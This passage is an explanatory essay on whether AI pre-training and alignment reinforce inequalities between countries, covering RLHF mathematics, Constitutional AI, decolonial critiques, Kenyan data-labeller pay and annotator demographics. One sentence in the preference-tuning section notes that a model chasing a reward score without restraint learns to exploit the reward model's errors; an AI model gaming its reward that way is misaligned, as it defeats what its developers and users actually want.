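# Whether AI training and alignment reinforce inequalities between countries

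## What the claim says and how a model is trained

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one piece at a time, choosing each piece using probabilities it learned from examples. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek all work this way. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the leading models, and people in nearly every country use them.

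Some researchers argue that these models strengthen countries that are already rich or powerful. They say that the text, human judgements and written rules that go into a model come mostly from such countries, and that the finished product serves those countries best. Hung (2026), in *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance*, concluded that training and alignment "reinforce existing geoeconomic and geopolitical asymmetries", meaning inequalities between countries in wealth, market power and political power. Other researchers hold that a model's bias follows the country of its developer, that the usual tests measure bias badly, or that a model sometimes favours poorer countries. Much of the dispute depends on what goes into a model, at which stage, and who supplies it.

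### Pre-training

Developers train a model in stages. In the first, called pre-training, they feed it very large amounts of text, much of it from the web, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next word well. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage gives the model a broad base of information and produces what developers call a base model.

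The text used at this stage comes from web authors such as journalists, forum users, encyclopaedia editors, programmers and government press offices, none of whom were hired to produce training data. Their share of the data depends on how much they publish, so a populous country with few people online may contribute very little.

A base model has learned language and facts but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a base model given the prompt "What is the capital of France?" may continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy, because it is extending a pattern. The later training stages, which turn it into an assistant that behaves as its developer intends, are called post-training or alignment.

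### Supervised fine-tuning

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce those answers, using the same next-word objective as before. After this, when asked for the capital of France, the model answers Paris.

The answers used in training increasingly come from other models rather than people. People wrote most of the roughly 10,000 examples for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for the field. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them written by models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Lambert judges that machine-written answers have largely replaced human ones at this stage, except on the hardest problems. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes combining human-written prompts with instructions generated by stronger "teacher" models.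 A model can therefore acquire a bias from its teacher's answers that its developers never chose.

### Preference tuning

Fine-tuning on examples teaches a model what an answer looks like, while preference tuning teaches it which of several answers people prefer. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model produces two or more answers to a prompt and a paid annotator marks the best one. These records are called preference data. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternatives.

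Companies hire annotators through freelance platforms and data vendors. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) found that OpenAI's annotators in 2022 lived mostly in Southeast Asia and Anthropic's in the United States. It also found that later documents give much less information.

The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r. The usual basis is a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It sets the probability that answer a beats answer b at the logistic function of the gap between their scores:

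P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(a) − r(b)]))

The predicted chance that an annotator picks answer a over answer b depends only on the gap between their scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means 73 percent, and a gap of 2 means 88 percent. The gap is the log-odds of a over b, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If annotators pick a over b in 73 comparisons out of 100, the gap settles near 1. The only effect of the 27 choices of b is to make the gap somewhat smaller, because the reward model keeps one score per answer and no record of who judged it.

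In the last step the developer trains the assistant to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting far from where it started. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a model that chases the score without restraint learns to exploit its errors. This problem has an exact solution, which Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, write in the following form:

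new probability of y = base probability of y × exp(β × r(y)) ÷ Z

Here y is an answer, β sets how strongly the reward counts, and Z rescales the results so that they add up to one. (Lambert divides the reward by β instead, because in that version β is the weight of the penalty. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) uses the same convention with a different letter.) Real training only approximates this solution, whose "base" is usually a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, relies on the same two formulas but skips the separate reward model.

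For any two answers the second formula reduces to a sum:

log-odds after tuning = log-odds before tuning + β × [r(a) − r(b)]

Suppose that a model describes a trade dispute from the richer country's side 60 percent of the time and from the poorer country's side 40 percent of the time. With β at 1, a reward gap of 0 leaves the split unchanged. A gap of 1 in the richer country's favour moves it to 80–20, and a gap of 1 in the poorer country's favour moves it to 36–64. The formula itself favours neither side, so the direction of the shift depends on the judges.

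The result also depends on β, the strength of the tuning. If a model starts out equally likely to give either of two answers and judges split 73 to 27 between them, the tuned model reproduces that split when β is 1 but gives the majority's answer 95 percent of the time when β is 3. Because the formula multiplies the base model's probabilities, preference tuning cannot easily restore answers that pre-training left out. If the base model gives one answer once in a thousand times and a rival nearly all the rest, the first answer needs a reward advantage of about 7 (at β = 1) to become equally likely.

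### AI feedback and written rules

According to Lambert, a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while a model's costs less than a cent. Many developers therefore use AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human annotator.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, is the best-known early version of training on a model's feedback. Staff write a list of principles, called the constitution. A model drafts an answer, then repeatedly criticises and revises it, using one principle each time, and the company fine-tunes a model on the final drafts. A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one in each pair that better fits a given principle. The company uses these choices to train a reward model, just as it would use a human annotator's. OpenAI publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave.

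A few people drafting rules can now steer a model's behaviour, which once took many thousands of separate human choices. Chalkidis examined the public documentation of six model families from five companies and judged that in every case the development team most likely set the objectives on its employer's behalf. In half the cases the documents did not identify who had decided. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that their model followed "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", as well as those of the annotators. Rules can also counter a skew. Anthropic's constitution, for example, borrowed from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and encouraged attention to non-Western perspectives.

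Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but not very biased, while AI preference data is biased but not very noisy. A tired annotator makes scattered mistakes, whereas a biased judge model repeats the same bias across the whole dataset.

Training recipes have grown longer since 2022. The one in *Rufus-Air* (2026) has eight stages. It starts with supervised fine-tuning on 9 million samples, followed by six rounds of training on reasoning, code, instruction-following and tool use. The last stage uses human feedback to shape open-ended answers that no program can mark right or wrong, including most answers about politics, culture and history. The stages may also become less distinct. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses one procedure for both fixed text and model-generated text, so the stages need not differ in method. Tracing a bias in a model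 trained this way would mean finding which data caused it and when in training that data was used, rather than which stage was responsible.

### Four links

The claim that alignment reinforces inequality between countries is a chain with four links.

1. The inputs are skewed: text, judgements and rules come disproportionately from certain countries.
2. The skew changes how the model behaves.
3. Alignment adds to the skew, and does not merely pass on what pre-training put there.
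4. The behaviour changes the distribution of wealth or power between countries.

The claim that AI *reflects* inequality requires only the first two. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) gives an example. Researchers had models predict how people around the world perceive support for climate action, and the errors tended to be smaller for richer and better-connected countries. For Google's Gemini, the correlation between error and income per head was −0.52. The researchers attribute the pattern to training data that comes mainly from rich, connected countries. Income explained at most 27 percent of the variation in any model's errors, so there are many exceptions. The pattern could also exist even if alignment contributed nothing to it and no country lost money because of it.

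The second link needs testing even where the first looks obvious, because American models do not necessarily side with the United States. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) had four models, three of them American, vote on 5,555 contested United Nations resolutions. Their votes placed all four farther from the United States than from any other permanent member of the Security Council.

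The sum of log-odds gives the third link an exact meaning. Alignment adds to a skew when the reward gap favors the same answer as the base model. A gap of zero leaves the skew unchanged, and a gap in the opposite direction counteracts it. This can be tested by comparing a model before and after tuning. However, the two terms of the sum are not independent, because developers build reward models out of language models. Christian and colleagues describe two reward models that one developer trained on identical preference data. When scoring one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever, the one built on Meta's Llama gave its top scores to variants of "Freedom" and the one built on Google's Gemma to variants of "Love". A skew that grows during alignment may therefore still come partly from pre-training.

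Evidence for the fourth link has to come from outside the model, from trade, wages, investment or diplomacy, because a biased answer has no economic effect unless someone acts on it.

The claim that *alignment reinforces* inequality is true only if all four links hold. A critic who gives up the third link can still hold that AI training as a whole reinforces inequality, because of pre-training. Ownership is a separate issue, since gaps between countries may widen if the profits of AI flow to a few of them, even if every answer a model gives is perfectly balanced.

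### Which countries

Writers on this subject usually divide the world into a Global North of richer, historically dominant countries and a Global South of poorer, often formerly colonised ones. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade body, defines the South as Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia and the Middle East (except Israel, Japan and South Korea), and Oceania (except Australia and New Zealand). The American activist Carl Oglesby used the phrase "Global South" in 1969, writing against the Vietnam War. In the 1980s the German politician Willy Brandt drew a line between rich and poor countries based on income per head. "Global South" gradually came to seem more polite than "Third World" or "developing countries".

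Plenty of people whom it describes dislike it. Radiya-Dixit and Christin (2025), in *Same Stereotypes, Different Term*, interviewed 20 scholars and practitioners of AI ethics working in ten countries and drew out four objections:

- **It lumps unlike countries together.** One interviewee observed that China and India have a bargaining power that Ghana and Zimbabwe lack. Another, from South Africa, described China building Africa's internet cables, and setting the terms, under the banner of a shared South.
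- **It works as a polite word for backward.** An Ethiopian panellist kept getting questions about AI regulation "in Africa", a continent of more than 50 states with their own laws.
- **It suggests that people there cannot handle technology.** After police facial recognition led to unlawful arrests at a New Year celebration in Copacabana, a Brazilian interviewee recalled, the media blamed Brazilian incompetence and left the technology alone.
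- **It pictures influence as running one way,** from centres that sell to peripheries that buy, though the minerals and much of the cheap labour behind AI flow in the opposite direction.

Even so, 18 of the 20 had used the term in their public writing, only two of them in openly critical ways, and several said they did so because reviewers and funders expect it. The sample was small, English-speaking and highly educated, with few people from government or industry, so the findings show what the objections are but little about how widely people share them. Radiya-Dixit and Christin advise naming the region or country instead, and doubt that a substitute such as "Majority World" would avoid the same stereotypes.

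The first objection weakens the claim about AI the most. UNCTAD classifies China as part of the South, but China builds some of the world's leading models. Under that definition, evidence that models favour China would count as a gain for the South, even though it would not help Chad.

A second label, WEIRD, stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, and describes the societies that research and data over-represent. It overlaps only partly with the North, which includes Japan, a non-Western country. The label also draws attention to differences between people, such as education, that a count by nationality misses. An annotator in Manila with a university degree is recorded as Southern in such a count, but may have more schooling than most of the people the count is supposed to represent.

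## The view that AI training continues colonial and economic dependence

Some scholars trace the imbalance in AI to colonial rule and the trade patterns it left behind. They argue that poorer countries once supplied raw materials and cheap labour while richer countries owned the finished goods and set the standards, and that AI repeats this arrangement with data and models. Their view combines a claim about whose knowledge counts with a claim about who owns and earns what, and either claim could be true without the other.

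### Coloniality and dependency

The Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano used the phrase "coloniality of power" for hierarchies that outlived colonial government. An independent country can still rank people by race, trade on colonial terms and treat European knowledge as universal. In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) apply the idea to AI. They suggest that technology companies now act as "metropoles", or centres of power, with consumers and civil society as the dependent "periphery".

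The economic argument draws on dependency theory. In the mid-twentieth century the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch argued that countries exporting raw commodities and importing manufactured goods fall behind, because the gains from growth accumulate in the manufacturing countries. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe a similar cycle in AI. Countries without chips, data centres and specialists buy systems designed for other places, foreign firms then dominate the local market, and skilled people leave for better-paid jobs abroad, which makes it even harder to build systems at home. The United States has almost half of the world's data centres, while only 27 percent of people in low-income countries have internet access. Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, reports that companies from outside Africa own most of the continent's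 submarine cables, fibre networks and data centres.

Reliance on Chinese AI would be a form of economic dependence, but it would not clearly continue a colonial relationship. Okolo and Raji report that China holds 69.7 percent of AI patents and the United States 14.2 percent. A country that replaces an American model with a Chinese one still depends on a foreign supplier, though not a Western one. Mohamed and colleagues quote a 2017 prediction by the investor Kai-Fu Lee that developing countries will have to bargain with whichever country, China or the United States, sells them most of their AI software, and will end up as its "economic dependent". That prediction does not depend on a colonial past. Okolo and Raji also see some movement away from dependence, with India building up its own capabilities and the African Union adopting an AI strategy in 2024.

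### Oppression, exploitation and dispossession

Mohamed and colleagues sort the harms into three kinds, which Zhang and Lu, in *Beyond Preference Aggregation*, later applied to alignment.

Algorithmic oppression occurs when an automated system strengthens an existing social hierarchy. Zhang and Lu cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a risk-scoring procedure disproportionately targeted immigrant families, many with ties to former Dutch colonies.

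Algorithmic exploitation means that an industry takes unfair advantage of people in a weak position. The main example is low-paid data work, and another is testing products where the law is weak. According to Mohamed and colleagues, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica tested its tools on elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, partly because data protection there was looser than in Britain.

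The meaning of "algorithmic dispossession" has shifted, and evidence for one meaning is not evidence for the other. Mohamed and colleagues used the term for rules that concentrate power, assets or rights in a few hands, and gave the example of India, Indonesia and South Africa refusing to sign a declaration on data flows at the 2019 G20 summit. Zhang and Lu mean something closer to a loss of intellectual standing, in which whoever chooses the datasets, benchmarks and alignment procedures decides what counts as knowledge.

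*Insidious by Design* (McKenna and Tshuma, 2026) offers some evidence for the second meaning. The two South African academics put 112 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot. In 96, they asked for a story about a character with one of twelve names. A character called Nompilo Tshuma, after one of the researchers, lived in a poor area and drew strength from her family's sacrifices. A character with the Afrikaner name Schalk had a bursary and an engineering society to join. The other 16 prompts were about development, and McKenna and Tshuma found that the answers left out Southern explanations of why some countries are poor. They call their findings suggestive. Sixteen answers are too few to show how common the omission is, and a test of finished chatbots cannot show whether pre-training or alignment caused it. McKenna and Tshuma also grant that the models can write about African thinkers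 on request, so their complaint is about what users get without asking.

Varshney (2023), in *Decolonial AI Alignment*, argues that companies practise moral absolutism when they align models. A company treats its own ethics as right for everyone, trains them into a closed model and sells the model around the world. Varshney questions even the seemingly uncontroversial values "helpful" and "harmless", asking to whom the model is helpful and harmless. Although Anthropic's borrowing from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights looks like a correction to a Western skew, Varshney considers it another case of moral absolutism because the Declaration also claims to hold everywhere.

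Varshney's alternative comes from Hindu moral philosophy, in which *viśeṣa-dharma* means the right conduct for a particular person in a particular situation. A soldier, for example, may believe in non-violence and still fight. Varshney argues that the people who use a model should likewise be able to tune it to their own values, including values they pass on through stories rather than commandments. Varshney's example is UlizaLlama, which Jacaranda Health made for East Africa. The organisation trained Meta's openly available Llama 2 further on 322 million tokens (pieces of words) of Kiswahili and tuned it to answer questions about health and farming.

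The example also limits the argument. If a health organisation can retrain an American model, then whether a company imposes its values depends a good deal on whether it releases its models, which is a business decision that can change. (Varshney works for IBM and discloses its membership of the AI Alliance, which favours open models.) Another difficulty is that a community may want its model to demean a minority within it. The Hindu tradition's common duties, such as not harming others, would rule this out, but a developer who enforces them reintroduces some universal rules.

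### Why adding up preferences may not be neutral

Zhang and Lu aim at an assumption behind preference tuning, namely that people's preferences are neutral raw material. Their argument can be set out like this:

1. What people prefer, and what they dare to say they prefer, depends on their schooling, language, work and security.
2. Colonial history and present inequality have spread these things unevenly.
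3. Preference tuning takes people's recorded choices as given and combines them into one score.
4. A procedure that takes such choices as given carries the inequality behind them into its result.

On this view, combining preferences would not be neutral even if everyone on Earth had an equal vote. This makes the objection more fundamental than the one about unrepresentative samples.

In a hypothetical example, a hundred annotators compare two answers to a worker who asks whether to join a union. If their own jobs were secure, 60 would pick the answer in favour of joining. But 20 of the 60 fear their employer and pick the other one, so the recorded vote is 40 for joining and 60 against. This changes the reward gap from 0.41 in favour of joining to 0.41 against. A model that was evenly split before training will then recommend joining 40 percent of the time when β is 1 and 23 percent when β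 is 3, compared with 60 and 77 percent if the annotators had been secure. Hiring ten thousand annotators would not change these figures if the same share of them were afraid.

The first premise is hard to deny, but it applies to everyone, since a Californian's preferences are also shaped by circumstances. Unless there is some way to tell a distorted preference from an ordinary one, the argument discredits all preferences, including those of the people Zhang and Lu want developers to hear. Anyone who claims to know the difference will sometimes have to tell poor people that they do not really want what they say they want, as colonial officials often did.

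Not being neutral is also different from favouring rich countries. The fear in the example helps employers in rich and poor countries alike. To show that the distortion reinforces inequality between countries, Zhang and Lu would need evidence about which countries it usually favours, and they present no new data.

Zhang and Lu's own remedy is to change who has authority rather than to correct preferences, with three commitments. People who bear the harms of AI, such as content moderators and speakers of neglected languages, should help to shape and contest what systems do. Developers should pay more attention to people's position in the system, such as their working conditions and reliance on a platform, and less to their nationality. Solidarity between people in different countries who face the same risks should replace totals of preferences by group. Zhang and Lu point out that a highly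 paid programmer and an insecure content moderator in one country may have little in common, which is a fair criticism of any scheme that gives each country a voice. But they call their proposal a critical lens more than a blueprint. It has no rule for what to do when moderators in Nairobi and Manila disagree, so a developer who consulted both would still have to decide how to combine their answers.

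### What data workers do and earn

The evidence about labour is more concrete. Data workers label images and text, compare or correct a model's answers, and screen out disturbing material. The best-known report on them is TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023). OpenAI had hired Sama, a San Francisco company with staff in Kenya, Uganda and India, to label passages of text describing child sexual abuse, murder, torture and suicide. Tech Newsday's summary of the investigation, *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers who are making platform less toxic* (2023), reports that the labellers earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour, and that OpenAI confirmed Kenyan workers had helped build its tool for tagging problematic content. The trade news site BigDATAwire reports that the lowest-paid workers took home $1.32 to $1.44 an hour after tax.

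Zhang and Lu are not quite right to cite this report as a case of reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to TIME, the labels trained a separate program to recognise hate speech, violence and sexual abuse. The Kenyan workers sorted text into categories rather than choosing between a chatbot's answers. The report is therefore good evidence about pay and exposure to horrible material, but much weaker evidence about whose preferences ChatGPT learned.

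In *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Koebler (2026) found similar conditions in Nairobi three years after TIME's report. Michael Geoffrey Asia had spent eight hours a day annotating pornography for an AI data company, then worked a second job posing as AI sex chatbots, switching personas as an algorithm directed. Asia, who developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder, is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan group that campaigns for better pay, mental health care and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. Koebler writes that these workers often earn a few dollars a day.

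Some of the workers, as well as academics, make the colonial comparison. At one of the association's events, a speaker compared technology companies to the Imperial British East Africa Company, which once ran the territory, and told the audience that they were "at the bottom of the bottom".

Several disputes have reached the courts or the press, though most involve people who moderated social media rather than trained AI. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni) reports that 30 former moderators are demanding 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings, or 120 million each, and that one accuses Meta and Sama of abuse, intimidation and dismissing people who don't comply. *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* (Nabiswa) reports that more than 100 former workers want someone held accountable for conditions they call exploitative. *Meta Faces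 Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) describes a dispute over who should answer to moderators who say the work damaged their mental health. These cases are relevant to AI training because the same contractor did both kinds of work and the harm comes from the same sort of material. However, they are allegations by people with a grievance, so they cannot show how a typical labeller fares.

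Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reported that the company issued redundancy notices in April after trying and failing to keep the Meta work. In November, Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026) reported that Sama was winding down altogether.

Whether the wages were low depends on the comparison. When TIME published its report, OpenAI was reportedly in talks with investors at a valuation of $29 billion. Doubling the pay of 1,000 full-time labellers from $2 to $4 an hour would cost about $4 million a year, roughly one seven-thousandth of that valuation. However, the valuation reflects the profits investors expected in the future, not money OpenAI already had.

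The wages look better when compared with the alternatives nearby. BigDATAwire cites a 2018 BBC report which estimated that about three quarters of Sama's Kenyan workers lived in Kibera, a Nairobi slum with about 50 percent unemployment. Many of them might otherwise have had no wage at all. But unemployment in a slum is a crude basis for judging the pay for a job that consists of careful reading. A better comparison would be what Nairobi offices pay people with similar schooling, adjusted for the risk to mental health.

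Demand is also shifting from general labellers to expert annotators, as models take over the routine writing and judging of answers and leave people mainly with the hardest problems. A labeller in Nairobi without specialist training is therefore more likely to lose the work than to move up to a better-paid version of it. Dependency theorists locate the harm in relying on a buyer who could leave, which is more consistent than counting the work purely as a harm, since its disappearance would then be good news.

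### Whose judgement an annotator records

Annotators usually work from written guidelines, so a model trained by Kenyans may not pick up Kenyan values. The developer or its contractor decides what counts as hateful, polite or helpful, and the annotators' job is to apply those decisions. Varshney writes that vendors push workers to project the client's values into their feedback, and that withholding pay is the mildest method they use.

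Annotators' own outlook matters more when the guidelines leave more open. Suppose the guidelines settle 90 percent of comparisons and annotators follow their own taste in the rest. If only 30 percent of the workforce likes the kind of answer the guidelines favour, that answer wins 93 percent of the time. Moving the work to a country where 70 percent like it raises the figure only to 97 percent. If the guidelines settle only 10 percent of comparisons, the same two workforces would choose that answer 37 and 73 percent of the time, so the choice of country would determine which answer the model learned to prefer.

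Hiring annotators in the global South can change a model's values, but only where the guidelines leave room for personal judgement. Annotators told to pick "the more helpful answer" have much more room than those applying a forty-page policy on hate speech. Researchers who study annotator pools often count where annotators live, but those counts don't show how much judgement the guidelines allow.

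### The paradox of participation

Png uses the term "paradox of participation" for inclusion that leaves power where it was: people take part in discussions, but others still set the agenda and control the money. Png was writing about AI governance, not annotation. Png notes that Europe and North America accounted for 58 percent of the work on AI policy and governance frameworks and Africa for 1.4 percent, and that organisations tried to fix this by inviting more Southern representatives. Png calls such inclusion "procedural and numeric" and argues that it can continue indefinitely without improving the position of the people it includes.

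The idea extends easily to alignment. Kenyan annotators help make a model, but they do not write the guidelines, set the strength of the tuning or decide whether to release the result. This lack of control is not limited to the South. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, cites a review of 80 participatory AI projects, the vast majority of which consulted people on narrow details and gave them no real power to decide.

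In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) looked for the paradox in the testing of AI models. For twelve African evaluation projects, they recorded who designed the tests and who controlled the computers, funding and model access the tests relied on. When Africans designed a project but others controlled those resources, the project was at most partly independent.

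They also examined three joint exercises by an international network of government AI safety institutes. In the 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute built test tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated data into Kiswahili and contributed to the analysis. The report lists Kenyan staff as co-authors. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and no document shows Kenya running any of the models.

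This supports Png up to a point. But most of the network's ten members are high-income countries, and the same division of labour appeared among them, with the institutes that led each exercise also running the models. Germany or Canada may be in much the same position as Kenya when it joins a project that others lead. This suggests that some of the paradox comes from how people organise joint work rather than from colonial history. Kenya's part also grew over time, from annotation to designing tasks. Adan and colleagues worked from published documents, so Kenya may have done more than those documents describe.

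### The reply that people choose the work

One reply to the charge of exploitation is that people take data work because it beats their other options. Sama said it had helped more than 50,000 people out of poverty. The critics concede part of this. Mohamed and colleagues write that data work brings economic development and flexible hours, but also very low pay and little care for working conditions. Varshney mentions exceptional cases in which the work has lifted up whole communities.

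The reply shows that if a worker in Kibera chooses labelling over unemployment, banning the work would probably leave that worker worse off, at least in the short run. But the terms may still be unfair. A deal can leave both sides better off and still give nearly all the gain to one of them, as when the owner of the only well in a desert sells water to a thirsty traveller. Choice also counts for less when people don't know what they are choosing. Someone who accepts a labelling job may not foresee months of insomnia, and non-disclosure agreements make it hard for former workers to warn them.

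A country's dependence on outsourcing jobs can harm people who never chose to take those jobs. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that Kenya's government wants outsourcing jobs so badly that it has in effect taken Meta's side in court. The case is about whether Meta's algorithms spread hatred during the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, not wages. This is an opinion piece, but it is plausible that a state that needs a company's jobs will hesitate to regulate the company. Individual workers don't take that into account when they sign a contract.

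Sama's collapse fits arguments both for and against outsourcing, and the two are compatible. Defenders can say that lawsuits over bad jobs led to the loss of those jobs, and Sama itself blamed the lawsuits. Critics can say that a firm that has to lay off over a thousand people when one foreign client leaves was never a route out of dependence.

Exploitation does not automatically widen the gap between countries, and the gap can widen even when the poorer country gains. If a project pays Kenyan workers $1 million and earns its American owner $100 million, Kenya is richer than it would have been without the project, but the difference between the two countries is larger. Anyone who says that AI training "reinforces" inequality should specify whether poorer countries lose or gain less than richer ones. The labour evidence so far fits the second reading better, though only measurements of trade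 and income could settle the question.

### What would count against the view

Several parts of the view make predictions that could fail, although theories about colonial power have a reputation for explaining any outcome. Under such a theory, a company could be accused of exclusion if it ignores African annotators and of extraction if it hires them. Mohamed and colleagues recognise part of the danger and warn that pairs such as metropole and periphery can reduce people's lives to "the West and the rest".

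A survey comparing labellers with similar office workers in the same city would do much to test the charge of exploitation. That charge would be much weaker if labellers earned more per hour, stayed healthy and moved on to better jobs. The existing evidence comes largely from journalism and lawsuits, which select for the worst cases.

To test whether annotators carry their own values into a model, a developer could give the same prompts and guidelines to annotators in Kenya and the United States, train one model on each set of judgements, and compare the results with opinion polls in both countries. If the model trained on Kenyan judgements moved clearly towards Kenyan opinion, annotators' values would be shaping it, and the argument about guidelines would be wrong or at least exaggerated.

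The colonial part of this view is harder to test. Mohamed and colleagues note that many data workers live in former colonies, and Zhang and Lu name Kenya, India and the Philippines. But all three are also poor countries where many people speak English, which is reason enough for an American company to hire there. Researchers could compare former colonies with countries that were never colonized, such as Thailand and Nepal, matching them on income, internet access and English proficiency. If workers and users in the never-colonized countries fared just as badly, colonial history would add little to an explanation based on poverty.

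A defender of the view can reply that people in Kenya and India speak English because Britain ruled them, and people in the Philippines because the United States did. Holding English constant would therefore remove one of the channels through which colonialism works. This is right, but it changes the claim to one about colonial history as a distant cause of today's language skills and incomes. A policy that dealt with incomes directly would not need to mention that history.

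The theory also covers inequality within countries, so it fits badly with a question about inequality between them. Mohamed and colleagues discuss two cases from rich countries, in which officials tried out predictive systems on Māori families in New Zealand and on mainly African-American neighbourhoods in New Orleans. The theory would count those groups as disadvantaged and a software executive in Lagos as advantaged.

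Finally, part of the view is a moral claim, which no survey could refute. Zhang and Lu think that people who bear the risks of AI should have more say over it than people who do not. This claim does not depend on any belief about colonial history. People who reject it because they think everyone's preferences should count equally can still agree that $1.32 an hour is too little pay for reading descriptions of child abuse.

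## The view that unrepresentative data and annotators are the cause

Many AI researchers give a less political explanation than the colonial one. They treat a model's opinions as an estimate from a sample of humanity and argue that the sample is unrepresentative, with too much English text and too many judgements from small groups of graduates. Pollsters have the same problem when their calls reach mostly retired people, and they can correct it by finding more younger people or giving more weight to the few they reached. If these researchers are right, developers could correct a model's skew without changing who owns it.

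This view can be partly tested. If it is right, a model's answers should be closest to the opinions of the people who supplied most of the text and judgements it was trained on, and using text and judgements from different people should change the answers.

### Who wrote the text

Many developers start with Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. English accounts for somewhat over 40 percent of the pages in recent crawls, while Hindi, which around 600 million people speak, accounts for about 0.2 percent. Developers then filter this text and add other sources, which can raise the English share much further. Meta reported that the pre-training text of Llama 2, its 2023 model, was about 90 percent English and that no other identified human language reached 0.2 percent. For Llama 3, a year later, Meta reported that about 8 percent of the mix was multilingual text.

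The share of training data in each language doesn't show how much comes from each country, since newspapers in Lagos and Mumbai also publish in English. Developers rarely publish a count by country, so the nearest substitute is a count of who assembles datasets. *Towards culturally-appropriate AI for health in the majority world* cites an audit of more than 1,800 datasets by the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace where training data comes from. The vast majority came from Europe and North America, followed by East Asia, mainly China. Creators in Africa and South America, where nearly a quarter of the world's people live, accounted for less than 0.2 percent. But an American team can assemble a dataset of Kiswahili text, so this figure is better evidence of who controls datasets than of whose words are in them.

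A model can learn disproportionately little from text that makes up a small share of its training data. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that, on average, a fact changes the model's parameters in proportion to how often it appears. Later updates from common material often overwrite those from rare facts. The training objective also rewards safe guesses. For example, a model that has seen little about a particular person in eighteenth-century France can lower its error by predicting "peasant", because that is usually right. By the same logic, a model trained on little text from a country may predict whatever is most common elsewhere.

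Web text also under-represents people within each country, because people who are offline write none of it. *Implicit bias in digital health* found that models reproduced attitudes to health more faithfully for internet users, for people with more education and income, and for countries where more people are online. The study attributes these differences to access to data. That is plausible, but countries with high internet use also tend to be richer, so it is hard to isolate the cause by comparing countries.

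### Who judged the answers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI to write and rank answers for InstructGPT. OpenAI's paper reports a voluntary survey, completed by 19 of them, that asked about ethnicity and nationality. About half identified as Southeast Asian. By nationality, 22 percent were Filipino, 22 percent Bangladeshi and 17 percent American. From these figures, Chalkidis describes 53 percent of the contractors as based in Southeast Asia and 17 percent in the United States, but the survey didn't establish where they lived.

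The contractors varied far less in age and education. Three quarters were under 35 and 90 percent had a degree. Although the pool was international, OpenAI selected it partly for agreeing with its researchers, a small team in California, about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better.

Anthropic did almost the reverse in its 2022 work behind the first Claude models. All its annotators lived in the United States, 68 percent were white, and over 70 percent had a degree. The company did not screen them for agreement and mostly let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, so their own tastes could affect the result more. Anthropic then published about 160,000 of the comparisons, and Meta mixed them with 1.4 million of its own to train the reward models for Llama 2, which shows that a developer can acquire American judgements by reusing data, even if it hires no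 American annotators.

Since then developers have disclosed much less. Chalkidis, whose survey runs to September 2025, found no information about annotators in OpenAI's reports from GPT-4 onwards. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 mention outside platforms that manage data workers, but no nationalities. Meta described the tests that some Llama 2 annotators had to pass, but did not give the annotators' number or background. Google wrote that it considered gender, age and ethnic diversity for "certain" data projects. The documents for Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen do not cover hiring. Anyone who claims today that a leading model reflects its annotators' nationality is therefore mostly guessing what that nationality is.

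One exception concerns a different kind of work. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for AI agents that operate a computer, and reports that the 25 annotators and reviewers supplied by a vendor included 14 people from India, six from Nigeria, two each from Brazil and Pakistan, and one from Ethiopia. None was from a rich country, and all were graduates who had passed an English test.

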